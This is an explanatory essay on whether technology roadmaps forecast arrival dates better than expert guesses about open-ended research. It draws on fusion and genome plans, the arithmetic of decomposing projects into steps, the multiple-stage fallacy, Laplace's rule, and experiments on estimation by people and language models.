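# Do technology roadmaps predict arrival dates better than forecasts about open-ended research?

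## What a roadmap date is and how to score it

A technology roadmap is a published plan that lists the steps to a technical goal and gives dates for them. Chipmakers, genome scientists and fusion laboratories have written such plans. Open-ended research is work towards a goal that nobody yet knows how to reach. There are no steps to list, so anyone who wants a date has to ask specialists for their best guess. It is hard to establish whether roadmap dates have been more accurate than these guesses, as one might expect, and whether the roadmap itself is the reason when they have.

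The question matters for forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) because people make them in both ways. Some forecasters choose a series of milestones, estimate how long AI developers will need to get from each one to the next, and add up those times to predict when a system could, for example, take over most of the work of AI research. Others ask experts directly for a date. A forecast built from milestones resembles a roadmap, but that is little reason to trust it if roadmaps have been accurate mainly because they covered technologies that already worked, or because whole industries spent money to keep to them.

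### What goes into a roadmap

Garcia and Bray (1997), of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, set out a standard procedure in *Fundamentals of Technology Roadmapping*. They insist that a roadmap start from a need, not from a favoured solution. In their example of an energy-efficient car, the participants first agree on what the car must do and set dated targets, such as 60 miles per gallon by 2000 and 80 by 2005. Next they choose the areas of technology that could help meet those targets, such as materials or engine controls, and turn the mileage target into a target for each area. To reach 80 miles per gallon, the controls may have to adjust the engine every so many milliseconds, which requires a processor of a certain speed. For each of these targets, the participants list the competing technologies that might reach it, estimate how fast each will mature, and mark the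 points at which they will select one or drop one. The participants' report should also name the "show-stoppers", the factors that would make the whole plan fail.

A company can do this privately, but outsiders can only check published roadmaps, which in practice are those of whole industries and governments. Garcia and Bray want companies to lead an industry roadmap, with customers, suppliers, government and universities taking part. Garcia's *Introduction to technology roadmapping* describes the result as a set of performance targets and milestones that the industry agrees on, along with a common path for research. Such plans typically reach at least 10 to 15 years ahead, with intermediate points every three to five years. These points are useful to a sceptical reader only if they are true milestones, meaning steps worded precisely enough that an outsider can tell whether and when somebody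 reached them.

Garcia and Bray list forecasting as only one of several uses for a roadmap. A roadmap also helps people agree on what they need and coordinate who develops what, and a company can show it to customers as marketing. In *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), the National Research Council judges a technology forecast mainly by whether people make better decisions with it than without it, rather than by its accuracy. The council also describes "backcasting", in which planners imagine a future and work back from it to the present, producing a roadmap on the way. If the imagined future already has a date, planners have to fit the steps to that date, which is a reasonable way to organise work but a poor way to find out when it will finish.

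Roadmaps and open-ended research are the ends of a scale. *Bringing the Fuzzy Front End into Focus*, another Sandia paper, by Beck, Boyack and colleagues, puts well-established fields at one end, where an organisation has a history and knows where the technology is going, and the "fuzzy front end" at the other, where even the applications are at an early stage. Many real programmes lie in between. Garcia and Bray acknowledge that a difficult target may need breakthroughs in several technologies, and they advise following more than one path when uncertainty is high. A roadmap that depends on a breakthrough therefore sets a date for some open-ended research.

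Both ends of the scale can appear in one document. The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) laid out five versions of the same programme, which differed mainly in funding. For the version it treated in detail, it gave 1998 as the year a demonstration reactor would operate. For the cheapest, called "level of effort research", it gave no date and warned that the work might never lead to a practical power system.

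### Targets, forecasts and conditions

A target is a figure or date that somebody asks others to reach, whatever that person privately expects, such as 60 miles per gallon by 2000. A forecast states what someone expects to happen, and when. In 1977, a group of energy analysts expected the average American car to do 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, quotes their figure as one of the old forecasts precise enough to check. The two numbers are compatible, since the target is for a car that engineers should build and the forecast is for the average car on the road, but they show how far a target can be from an expectation for the same year. Engineers who fall short of 60 have missed a goal, but nobody was necessarily wrong about what would happen. Scoring their target as a forecast assumes they expected to reach it, which they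 may not have.

A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition is met. The fusion date of 1998 was conditional because it assumed that Congress would pay for the version of the programme that the planners called "aggressive". The plan for the human genome was also conditional. *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), by the U.S. Department of Energy and National Institutes of Health, put the cost at about $200 million a year for roughly 15 years, and its goals for the first five years assumed that funding would quickly reach that level.

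If the funding that a roadmap assumes never comes, there are two defensible ways to score its date. Someone judging the planners' skill should set the forecast aside as untested. Someone who only wants to know when the technology will arrive should count a miss, because a date that depends on an unlikely budget is unreliable. To use such a date, a reader also needs to know how likely the funding is. Suppose engineers give a reactor an 80 per cent chance of running by a certain year with full funding and almost none without it, and suppose full funding has a 25 per cent chance. The reactor then has about a 20 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.25) of running by that year, though a reader who ignored the funding condition would think it likely.

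Dates also tend to come without any statement of confidence. Muehlhauser found that long-range forecasters seldom put numbers on how sure they were. Without such a number, "1998" could be the year by which the planners thought success as likely as not, or the earliest year they could defend.

### Turning a date into a score

Scoring a roadmap date relies mainly on three quantities. The forecast horizon is the number of years between making a forecast and the date in it. The timing error is the actual year minus the forecast year, so a positive number means the technology came late. The success window is the period around the forecast date in which an arrival counts as a hit. A common choice is 30 per cent of the horizon on either side, which comes from *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a study commissioned by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. A forecast made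 in 1990 for 2000 is then a hit if the event falls between 1997 and 2003. Where forecasters gave a range of years, Mullins used that range as the window.

The genome project's leaders told the US Congress in 1990 that they would finish by the end of 2005, and they announced completion in April 2003, according to *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003), a release from NHGRI, the US institute that helped to lead the work. The fusion planners' demonstration reactor, by contrast, has not been built.

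| | Human genome plan | Fusion plan, reference version |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the plan | 1990 | 1976 |
| Date in the plan | 2005 | 1998 |
| Horizon | 15 years | 22 years |
| Window either way | 4.5 years | 6.6 years |
| Outcome | finished in 2003 | not built by 2026 |
| Timing error | −2 years | at least +28 years, and growing |
| Score | hit | miss |

The choice of a 30 per cent window, which Mullins calls subjective, affects the verdict on the genome plan but not the one on the fusion plan. Mullins also tried other windows. At 10 per cent, the genome plan would have been allowed an error of 1.5 years and would have missed by being early. At 20 per cent it is a hit, as it is at 30 per cent. The fusion plan would have missed even with a window as wide as its whole horizon, because that window would have closed in 2020. It also misses if scored against the widest range of dates in the plan,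 1993 to 2005, which reflected different levels of funding and progress.

A percentage window also allows more years of error for distant dates, so a hit rate needs a baseline for comparison. Mullins calculated how often a random guess would succeed, assuming that an event is equally likely to fall in any of 59 years. That figure is the sum of the longest horizon in the collection (36 years) and the largest timing error left after trimming (23 years). The chance of a lucky hit is then the width of the window divided by 59. For a 15-year forecast, the window covers ten years, counting the forecast year itself, so the chance is 17 per cent. For a 22-year forecast it is 24 per cent, and the average over all horizons from one year to 36 is 21 per cent. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, did not find this baseline convincing, understandably, since hardly anybody forecasting a technology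 regards all of the next 59 years as equally likely. A stricter test would compare the forecast with a simple alternative available at the time, such as extending the existing trend in a straight line.

A worse defect of average timing errors is that they leave out the largest failures, because an event that has not happened has no timing error. Mullins could compute errors for only 236 of the 423 forecasts in the statistical sample. For the two plans in the table, the average timing error is −2 years, which makes the planners look slightly pessimistic. That average excludes the fusion plan until a reactor starts up. The hit rate counts the fusion plan as a failure, so any comparison of average errors needs to include hit rates too.

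### Why a raw comparison misleads

If someone scored every roadmap and every forecast about open-ended research this way, the roadmaps could prove more accurate for several reasons, even if listing the steps did nothing to help anyone predict the date.

The simplest explanation is selection, since people write roadmaps when they already know how to reach the goal. Beck and colleagues call planning relatively straightforward in established fields. A plan to do more of what already works should be more accurate than a guess about something nobody has done, regardless of who writes it or in what format. Similarly, Muehlhauser points out that sports and weather forecasters may score better than people who forecast rare disasters simply because their questions are easier.

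Roadmaps can also help to bring about the events they date. Garcia and Bray report that Sematech, the American chip industry's research consortium, judged proposed projects partly by where they fitted in the industry's roadmap. When funding depends on the roadmap, a milestone in danger of slipping attracts attention and money, and the date holds because people worked to meet it. An investor could safely rely on such dates, but their accuracy does not carry over to forecasts that nobody is working to meet. Conversely, Vanston, the chairman of a forecasting consultancy, observes that the best forecasts often fail to come true because decision makers acted to prevent the predicted events. That applies more to warnings than to plans, since few people try to prevent what they have planned.

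A roadmap's score also depends on who defines arrival. For the genome project, "finished" was a technical term that allowed fewer than one error per 10,000 letters and left gaps where existing technology could not read the sequence reliably. Just under 400 of those gaps remained in 2003. By that standard the plan was a hit. If the goal had been the rough draft, which the consortium announced in June 2000, the timing error would have been −5 years, a miss on the early side. If the goal had been every letter, the project would still have been unfinished in 2003. The project's standard was sensible, but people running a programme usually have some say in how success is defined, and they rarely choose a definition under which they would be late.

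Revisions also make roadmap dates hard to score. Garcia and Bray recommend updating a roadmap regularly, and each new edition can move the dates. If we score only the last edition before the event, the forecast looks excellent, largely because its horizon has shrunk to a year or two. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine attributes of old forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. To score a roadmap fairly, we should therefore fix the edition and wording in advance and compare its date with forecasts that have a similar time horizon.

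Finally, much open-ended research never produces a date that can be scored. The lowest-budget version of the 1976 fusion programme is one example. Other forecasts name a year but leave the event vague. Muehlhauser quotes a 1964 prediction that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and asks whether a machine that passed IQ tests and did nothing else would qualify. Any scored collection omits such cases, and it is unclear whether this makes open-ended research look more or less predictable than it is. It looks less predictable if the people willing to name a year for an unsolved problem are the overconfident ones. But the collection also omits programmes that promised nothing and delivered nothing, which could make the research look more predictable.

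### The comparison that would settle it

A better test would forecast the same goal with and without a roadmap. Two similar groups of specialists would receive the same definition of success and the same information on the same day. One group would list the steps to the goal and date each one, while the other would give a date for the goal directly. Both would attach probabilities to their dates, and an outside judge would later judge the result. Either method could do better on a single goal by luck, so the organisers would have to repeat the test on many goals, some with a known route and some without.

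Almost no prospective experiments of this kind exist for long horizons. Muehlhauser considers a series of them the ideal way to study long-range forecasting, but notes that each would take ten years or more to produce a result. He looked for an existing study of a large and varied set of forecasts, made at least ten years ahead, that avoided the main flaws of the old record, and found none. The closest was the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked experts to forecast up to 25 years ahead. His questions covered topics such as elections, economic growth and defence spending, and only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due when he published his main results in 2005.

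Even the ideal experiment would measure only whether listing the steps helps people predict. It would not measure whatever a roadmap achieves by coordinating an industry's work. Measuring that would require randomly choosing which fields of technology get a roadmap and forbidding the others to write one, and it is hard to imagine an industry or a government agreeing to this.

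## Why breaking a goal into steps can help or mislead

Basic probability shows when listing the steps to a goal should help people predict when it will be reached. In this method, which forecasters call decomposition, they estimate each step and then combine the estimates. It works well when errors in the estimates for different steps offset one another. It misleads when forecasters combine the estimates by the wrong rule, miss some steps, or include steps the goal doesn't require.

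### Steps that follow one another

Suppose a plan has five steps, and each must finish before the next can start. The planners give each step a median of 2 years, meaning it is as likely to take less than that as more. A two-year step can finish at most two years early but may finish ten years late. The lognormal distribution is a common model for this asymmetry. In it, a step is as likely to take more than twice its median as less than half of it. With a spread of 0.5 (the standard deviation of the logarithm of the time), about two-thirds of outcomes fall between 1.2 and 3.3 years.

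Adding the five two-year medians gives 10 years, which is usually too short because, as Bernhardsson (2019) puts it in *Why software projects take longer than you think*, "means add, but medians do not". A project that is equally likely to last half a week, one week or two weeks has a median of one week but a mean of 1.17 weeks, because the longest outcome is a full week above the median and the shortest is only half a week below it. For a lognormal step with a spread of 0.5, the mean is 1.13 times the median. Each step with a two-year median then takes 2.27 years on average, and five of them take about 11.3.

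The spread of the total around that mean depends on whether the steps' errors are correlated. The standard deviation of one step is about 1.2 years. If the errors are independent, fast steps often offset slow ones, and the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of steps. For five steps, it is 1.2 × √5, or about 2.7 years. If every step runs late or early by the same proportion, the errors don't cancel, and the standard deviation of the total is five times that of one step, or about 6.0 years.

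| Five steps, each with a median of 2 years | Independent errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mean total | 11.3 years | 11.3 years |
| Median total | about 11 years | 10 years |
| Standard deviation | 2.7 years | 6.0 years |
| Range holding 90% of outcomes | about 7.5 to 16 years | about 4.4 to 23 years |
| Chance of finishing within 10 years | about 34% | 50% |

A single guess of 10 years for the whole project, with the same proportional uncertainty, would fall in the right-hand column. Listing the steps narrows the range only to the extent that the errors are independent.

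Real programmes lie between the two columns. Unconnected suppliers may make unrelated mistakes, but a budget cut delays every step, and an optimistic planner underestimates every step. Even weak correlation matters when there are many steps. With a correlation of only 0.2 between each pair, the standard deviation of the five-step plan rises from 2.7 years to 3.6. In a plan with 100 equal steps, the same correlation makes the standard deviation about 4.6 times what it would be if the steps were independent, so a very detailed plan can look far more precise than it is if the planner assumes independence. GAO, the US government's audit office, notes that correlation hardly affects the average finishing date in such calculations but matters to a manager who wants a date that the project has an 80 per cent chance of meeting.

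Steps also differ in how uncertain they are. Bernhardsson considers three independent tasks, each with a median of one week, but with spreads of 0.5, 1 and 2. The mean total is 10.2 weeks, and the most uncertain task accounts for 7.4 of them. Similarly, if a roadmap has several routine steps and one breakthrough, its date is about as reliable as the guess about the breakthrough, however carefully engineers have estimated the other steps.

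Bernhardsson also looked at a set of software projects in which the median project took exactly as long as its developers had estimated, but the mean project took 1.81 times as long. The curve he fitted to the overruns had such a heavy tail that its mean was infinite, which he reads, loosely, as a sign that some tasks are practically impossible. He acknowledges that this is a lot to conclude from one dataset. Still, the results fit the model's prediction that developers judge a typical task well but finish a long list of tasks late.

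### Strands that have to meet

Most large projects have several strands of work running side by side. Often all of them must be complete before the next stage can begin, so the slowest strand determines the date. If three independent strands each have an even chance of being on time, all three are on time in 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 per cent of cases. If each strand has a median of 10 years and a lognormal spread of 0.5, the median wait for the last of the three is about 15 years.

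Schedulers call this merge bias. Hulett (2000) simulated it in *Project schedule risk analysis*, starting with a path of five activities that a conventional schedule puts at 17 days. Because the activities could run late by more than they could finish early, the path took 21 days on average. When three identical paths had to meet at the end, the average rose to 24 days. Each path had about a 45 per cent chance of finishing by day 21, but the chance that all three would finish by then was only about 10 per cent, and almost none of the 5,000 simulated runs met the original 17 days.

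Planners long used the Program Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT), a method from the 1950s that misses this effect because it adds up average durations along the longest path and ignores the others. *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* describes an actual project in which PERT indicated to the manager that the chances of finishing on time were very good when they were very poor. The error is largest when the parallel paths have similar lengths and large uncertainties. A path with plenty of time to spare rarely delays the project.

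A programme milestone may depend on dozens of strands. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* gives the example of a US Coast Guard ship whose preliminary delivery had 57 activities leading directly into it and was already five days behind. If those activities were independent, each would need a 98.8 per cent chance of being on time for the delivery to have an even chance. Assuming independence is probably too pessimistic. Shared errors make a series of steps less predictable, but they reduce merge bias, because strands that are all early or all late together do not have to wait for one another. If errors were fully shared, a milestone that depended on three strands, each with an even chance of being on time, would still have an even chance.

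The effect reverses when the strands are alternatives and any one of them is enough. If three independent routes each have an even chance of succeeding on time, the chance that at least one does is 87.5 per cent. If each has a median of 10 years, the median wait for the first is about 6.6 years. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, found the case for running rival projects clearest when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the full system. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether the parallel lines on a roadmap are all required or are alternatives, because the same roadmap can imply a wait of 15 years in the first case and less than seven in the second.

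### Steps missing from the list

Planners can date only the steps they have thought of. Suppose the five-step plan needs a sixth step of the same size. The mean total rises from 11.3 to 13.6 years. If errors in the step estimates are independent, the chance of finishing within the announced 10 years falls from about 34 per cent to about 9 per cent. Better estimates of the five listed steps would not account for the missing one.

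An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, attributes overruns partly to things people discover only after starting work, like the tricky corners and cleaning up in a painting job. The Coast Guard ship also shows how incomplete a list can be. With 3,920 activities remaining, the programme's managers had recorded one risk, a failure in testing or installation, and GAO found it improbable that there was only one. People who want a programme approved also have a reason to keep the list short. GAO's *Assumptions, Sensitivity, and Risk Analysis* warns that advocates of a new system tend to underestimate its technical challenges.

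Planners can also list a step that turns out to be unnecessary, but they can drop it when a shortcut appears, whereas a missing step adds time without warning. If a plan adds up the durations of its steps, omissions should therefore make the predicted date too early on balance. This error should be largest in new fields, where planners have no finished project to copy the list from.

### Multiplying too many doubts

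A forecaster can also give each step a probability and multiply them. This method tends to err the other way, towards low odds and late dates. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, named this error the "multiple-stage fallacy". His main example was an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave him an even chance at each. Those chances multiply to 1.6 per cent, and Silver put Trump's odds at 2 per cent. Once Trump had passed four stages, the same method implied odds of 25 per cent, while prediction markets had him at 74 per cent.

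Yudkowsky's main objection is that the probability of a later stage has to assume success at all the earlier ones, and that people adjust too little when they only imagine those successes. Suppose a candidate must pass six stages and has an even chance of having strong support. With it he passes each stage with probability 0.9, and without it with probability 0.1. At the start, his chance of passing any given stage is 50 per cent. Multiplying six of those chances gives 1.6 per cent, but his real chance of passing all six is about 27 per cent, because the candidates who pass the first stage are mostly the strong ones. After four successes, the chance of passing the last two is 81 per cent. A technical programme works the same way if good staff and steady money help at every step, since reaching the early milestones is evidence that it has them.

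People also avoid giving probabilities near one, so listing more steps lowers the estimate whatever the subject. *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* takes a proposition whose correct probability is 90 per cent and splits it into two dozen parts. Giving each part a cautious-sounding 95 per cent brings the total down to 29 per cent. To reach 90 per cent, a forecaster who treats the parts as independent would have to give each one 99.6 per cent, which sounds reckless. Yudkowsky adds that forecasters often treat one route as the only one, and so count optional steps as requirements.

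Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that his probabilities had been conditional from the start and that he knew of no alternative route worth counting. He conceded that his first version had so many categories of "other" failure that they totalled 75 per cent, which he had since corrected. But he defended the method, arguing that working through the stages makes people think about what has to happen and helps against the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own tasks will take. He gave the example of companies that predict sales much better by multiplying the share of customers who complete each step of a purchase than by guessing the final figure.

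Multiplying the probabilities is sound because the chance that A, B and C all happen is the chance of A, times the chance of B given A, times the chance of C given A and B. Yudkowsky and Kaufman disagree about whether people can estimate these conditional probabilities. Kaufman acknowledges that two examples cannot settle this and asks for more. His sales example is weaker evidence than it looks, since a company can measure how many customers pass each step and correct its estimates every week. Someone forecasting a new technology has no such counts and may get only one attempt.

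Listing more routes to compensate isn't safe either. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite error, in which a forecaster combines slightly generous odds for many alternatives until success looks nearly certain. Ten independent routes with a 10 per cent chance each give a 65 per cent chance that at least one works. If all ten depend on the same missing discovery, that chance could be as low as 10 per cent.

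### When nobody knows the route

In open-ended research there may be no steps to add or multiply. In the simplest model, the hazard rate is constant, meaning that the chance of success is the same each year until success comes. If the rate is 0.05 a year and success can come at any moment, the chance of still waiting after *t* years is e^(−0.05*t*), or roughly 0.95^*t*. That chance falls to one half after about 14 years. The middle 90 per cent of outcomes runs from about 1 to 60 years.

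In this model, past failures don't bring success any closer, so if 14 years pass without success, the median further wait is still 14 years. But in a project with known steps, people can see how many remain, and their forecasts should improve as they finish each one.

The rate is usually unknown, and years of failure are evidence that it is low. Laplace's rule of succession uses those failures to estimate the chance of success next year. It initially assumes that every value of the yearly chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The unknown chance is then like a point dropped at random on a line from 0 to 1. Each year another point drops at random, and the research succeeds if the new point lands to the left of the first. After *n* failures, the original point is the leftmost of *n* + 1. Success next year requires the new point to be the leftmost of *n* + 2, and since each point is equally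 likely to be leftmost, the chance is 1/(*n* + 2).

The chance of failing again is therefore (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), then (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3) the year after, and so on. When we multiply these fractions, each numerator cancels the denominator before it, so the chance of no success in the next *t* years is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *t* + 1). This equals one half when *t* = *n* + 1, so after *n* years without success, the median further wait is *n* + 1 years. The uncertainty is very wide: the middle 90 per cent of waits run from about a twentieth of the median to 19 times it.

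In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson applied the rule to artificial general intelligence, meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person. Counting 64 years of failure from 1956, he got a 20 per cent chance of success by 2036. He rejected this calculation because the same rule would have given researchers in 1956 a 50 per cent chance of success in their first year and 91 per cent within ten. If the first-year chance is instead 1/*N*, and the forecast responds to failure in the same way, the median further wait after *n* years of failure is *n* + *N* − 1 years. With Davidson's example of 1/300, the wait is 363 years rather than 65 and the chance by 2036 is 4 per cent, so the starting assumption can outweigh decades of evidence.

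The choice of a year as the unit is also arbitrary. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) replace the rule with a formula that works in any unit. After a time *T* without success, the chance of no success in a further time *t* is 1/(1 + *t*/*T*), so the median further wait is *T*. They warn that this is still too optimistic for a hard problem that people have only just started working on. In *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs*, Sempere set out to test the original rule against 206 open conjectures in mathematics.

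Because research can consist of several unknown steps, Davidson compared a constant hazard with models in which researchers must complete steps in order. In these models, the yearly chance of success starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. After a few decades, the two kinds of model agreed to within a factor of two, because an observer who cannot tell how many steps remain must allow for the possibility that only one does.

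### What the record should look like

These models also say how often a forecaster who knew the true odds would score a hit with the usual 30 per cent window.

| What the forecaster knows | Date given | Chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| Five steps, independent errors | 10 years | about 73% |
| Five steps, fully shared errors | 10 years | 46% |
| No steps, but a hazard rate of 0.05 a year | 14 years | 21% |
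| No steps and an unknown rate, after *T* years of failure | *T* years | 15% |

The first two rows depend on the chosen spread of 0.5. The third hardly depends on skill, because with a constant hazard no choice of date has more than about a 22 per cent chance of a hit. For a 14-year forecast, Mullins's random guess would be a hit about 16 per cent of the time, so we could barely tell from a collection of old forecasts whether they came from a perfectly informed specialist or from someone picking years at random.

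If the models are roughly right, the historical record should show the following:

- At equal horizons, dates for goals with a known route should score far more hits than dates for goals without one, even if the forecasters are equally skilled.
- Plans that add up durations should run late more often than early, and the mean timing error should exceed the median, because a few steps overrun badly.
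- Milestones that need many components at once should slip more than the components do. Where several technologies compete to reach the same goal, the first should tend to arrive sooner than a forecast for any one of them.
- Errors within a programme should move together, so that one that misses its first milestones also misses later ones by a similar proportion.
- A roadmap that depends on a breakthrough should be about as inaccurate as a direct guess about the breakthrough.
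- Events to which forecasters gave low odds by multiplying many stages should happen more often than those odds imply.
- Forecasts for known routes should become more accurate as milestones pass. For goals without a route, the expected wait should stay the same or grow.
- Finishing dates should scatter around the planned year. If many fall exactly on it, the likely reason is that people worked to meet the date or adjusted what counted as finished, since nothing in the arithmetic of adding steps would produce such a cluster.

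## Experiments on estimating a task part by part

The arithmetic of combining steps starts from an estimate for each step, and people make systematic errors in those estimates. Researchers have studied these errors mostly in students and software developers, using tasks short enough to compare the estimates with the outcomes.

### The planning fallacy

The planning fallacy is the tendency to expect one's own project to go to plan despite knowing that most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would submit their final-year theses. The 33 who finished before the study ended had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. About 30 per cent of the students finished by their predicted date. When asked to assume that everything went as badly as it could, the students predicted 48.6 days on average,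 still about a week too short.

The predictions were still useful. Students who expected to take longer generally did, with a correlation of 0.77, so a supervisor who knew about the bias could have corrected much of it by multiplying every prediction by about 1.6.

The students' worst-case predictions were less optimistic than the ordinary ones but no more accurate, which also shows why bias and accuracy need separate measures. Imagining the worst cut bias, the average error when early and late misses can cancel, from 21.6 days to 6.9. The average size of a miss in either direction was 22.6 days for the ordinary predictions and 23.2 for the worst-case ones.

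In another of the studies, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. On average, 71 per cent of a student's remarks were about plans for doing the work, 3 per cent about possible obstacles and 1 per cent about past problems. The students were already thinking about how they would do the work, so asking them to list the steps might not help.

### Listing the steps

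In 2004, Kruger and Evans asked people to "unpack" a task, meaning to list its components, before estimating how long the whole would take. Moher writes in *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions* that people who unpacked a task gave longer estimates and showed less of the planning fallacy. The usual explanation is that listing the components reminds people of steps they would otherwise overlook.

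Unpacking a to-do list did not reduce the planning fallacy in a 2021 experiment with online workers. Carney (2023) reported in a poster that unpacking lengthened estimates only when the uncertainty was a matter of chance, such as traffic on the way to work. Carney had not yet tested whether the longer estimates were more accurate. If Carney's finding holds, unpacking may do little to lengthen estimates for open-ended research, where much of the uncertainty comes from gaps in knowledge rather than chance.

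People can also estimate each part of a task separately and add up the results. In three experiments, people allotted significantly more time in total to a task's subtasks than to the task as a whole, a difference known as the segmentation effect. Adding up the parts reduced the error when people were likely to underestimate the whole task, but produced too long an estimate when their estimate of the whole was about right.

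The extra time may come from adding up small estimates rather than from remembering forgotten steps. According to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, people tend to exaggerate small amounts and play down large ones, so ten small estimates could add up to too much. The evidence for this is mixed. Researchers asked 94 IT professionals about a real software project. The professionals expected developers to work more efficiently over 20 hours than over 100, but about as efficiently on two components of the project as on five.

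### Software teams

Professional estimators can likewise judge the effort for a whole project at once ("top-down") or add up estimates for its activities ("bottom-up"). *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort* (Jørgensen, 2004) compared the two methods using seven teams at a large IT consultancy, each with a project manager and one or two developers. Each team estimated two of the company's projects, which had taken 1,340 and 766 hours of work, using a different method for each.

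On the larger project, the bottom-up estimates were off by 23 per cent on average and the top-down ones by 45 per cent. On the smaller project, the errors were 31 and 55 per cent. Adding up activities roughly halved the error, probably because the teams understood the work better. They spent 49 per cent of their bottom-up discussions working out what the project involved, compared with 31 per cent of their top-down ones. The improvement didn't come from reducing optimism, because ten of the 14 estimates were too high.

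Two of the top-down teams remembered similar projects and how much effort those had taken, and their estimates were each off by 12 per cent. The other five top-down estimates were off by 67 per cent on average, and the seven bottom-up estimates by 26 per cent. Jørgensen recommends estimating bottom-up unless the estimators have experience of very similar projects or access to records of them.

This is a small study, and Jørgensen deliberately ran no significance tests. The teams were also more used to working bottom-up and had more time for it. He found only two earlier studies of the question. In one, bottom-up estimates were more over-optimistic than top-down ones. The other included two experiments, and bottom-up estimates were more accurate in only one.

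Neither method made the teams better at judging how uncertain their estimates were. The teams gave a minimum and a maximum effort for each project and were, on average, 86 per cent sure that the actual effort would fall between them. With each method, it did so 43 per cent of the time.

### When the parts are harder to estimate than the whole

Decomposition can also make estimates much worse. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) randomly assigned 280 people to estimate ten quantities either directly or by estimating components whose product gave the answer. The table shows the typical error for six of the quantities as a ratio, where 1 is a perfect answer and 2 means the estimate was twice or half the true figure.

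| Quantity | Error when estimated directly | Error when estimated from parts |
|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest in bushels | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* magazine | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| US bank failures in 1993 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |

Decomposition reduced the error for five of the six quantities in the millions or billions. It increased the error for three of the four small ones, but only the increase for Argentine immigrants was statistically significant. On that question, people disagreed as much about each component as about the answer, and their errors were not independent. Multiplication compounds such errors, so two components that are each 20 per cent too high give an answer 44 per cent too high. MacGregor's later review, *Decomposition for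 Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, repeats the warning about correlated errors and recommends decomposition mainly for highly uncertain quantities.

Estimating a task part by part, or decomposition, appears to reduce errors on average. Green and Armstrong (2012), in *Demand Forecasting*, cite MacGregor's finding that decomposition cut errors by 42 per cent in 15 tests where uncertainty was high. *Golden Rule of Forecasting* (2016) lists 17 comparisons, and the nine that reported the size of the effect showed an average error reduction of 35 per cent.

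Decomposition is unlikely to improve forecasts of technology dates as much. Much of the improvement in the 1994 experiment came from questions where people hardly knew how many digits the answer had. A forecast of "twelve years" is highly uncertain, but it is a small number in a familiar unit, and decomposition did poorly on small numbers. MacGregor and Armstrong also tested only multiplication, so their results are more relevant to multiplying the probabilities of several stages than to adding up the durations of steps.

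### Splitting forecasting questions

Since 2024, several teams have tested whether splitting a question into sub-questions helps people or language models predict real events. They mostly measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50 per cent gives a score of 0.25.

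The most favourable result comes from *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5 did online research on each of 500 questions about events in late 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro used that research to estimate a probability. In a second version, an AI agent also wrote three to five sub-questions for each question. GPT-5 researched and forecast those too, and Gemini 3 Pro received the results. The Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132 with sub-questions, and the version that used them scored better in 94.4 per cent of random resamples of the data.

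The whole improvement came from better calibration, meaning that events given a 70 per cent chance, for example, happened closer to 70 per cent of the time. The forecasts became slightly worse at separating events that happened from those that didn't. This result resembles the one for the thesis students' worst-case predictions, which were less biased but no better at anticipating individual outcomes, except that here the overall score improved.

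The sub-questions also brought extra research, carried out two days later, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from splitting. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) includes a control for extra effort, in which the system ran the same question ten times independently, with no related questions. Its Brier score still fell by 8.9 per cent. Bosse and colleagues' gain was about 6 per cent. The systems and questions differed, but repeated attempts can evidently produce an improvement of that size without splitting.

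Simply telling a model to split a question into parts seems to have little effect on accuracy. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024, using 100 questions. Compared with a plain request for a probability, asking a model to break the event into parts worsened the Brier score by 0.007, and asking it to break up the time period improved the score by 0.008. Neither difference was statistically significant.

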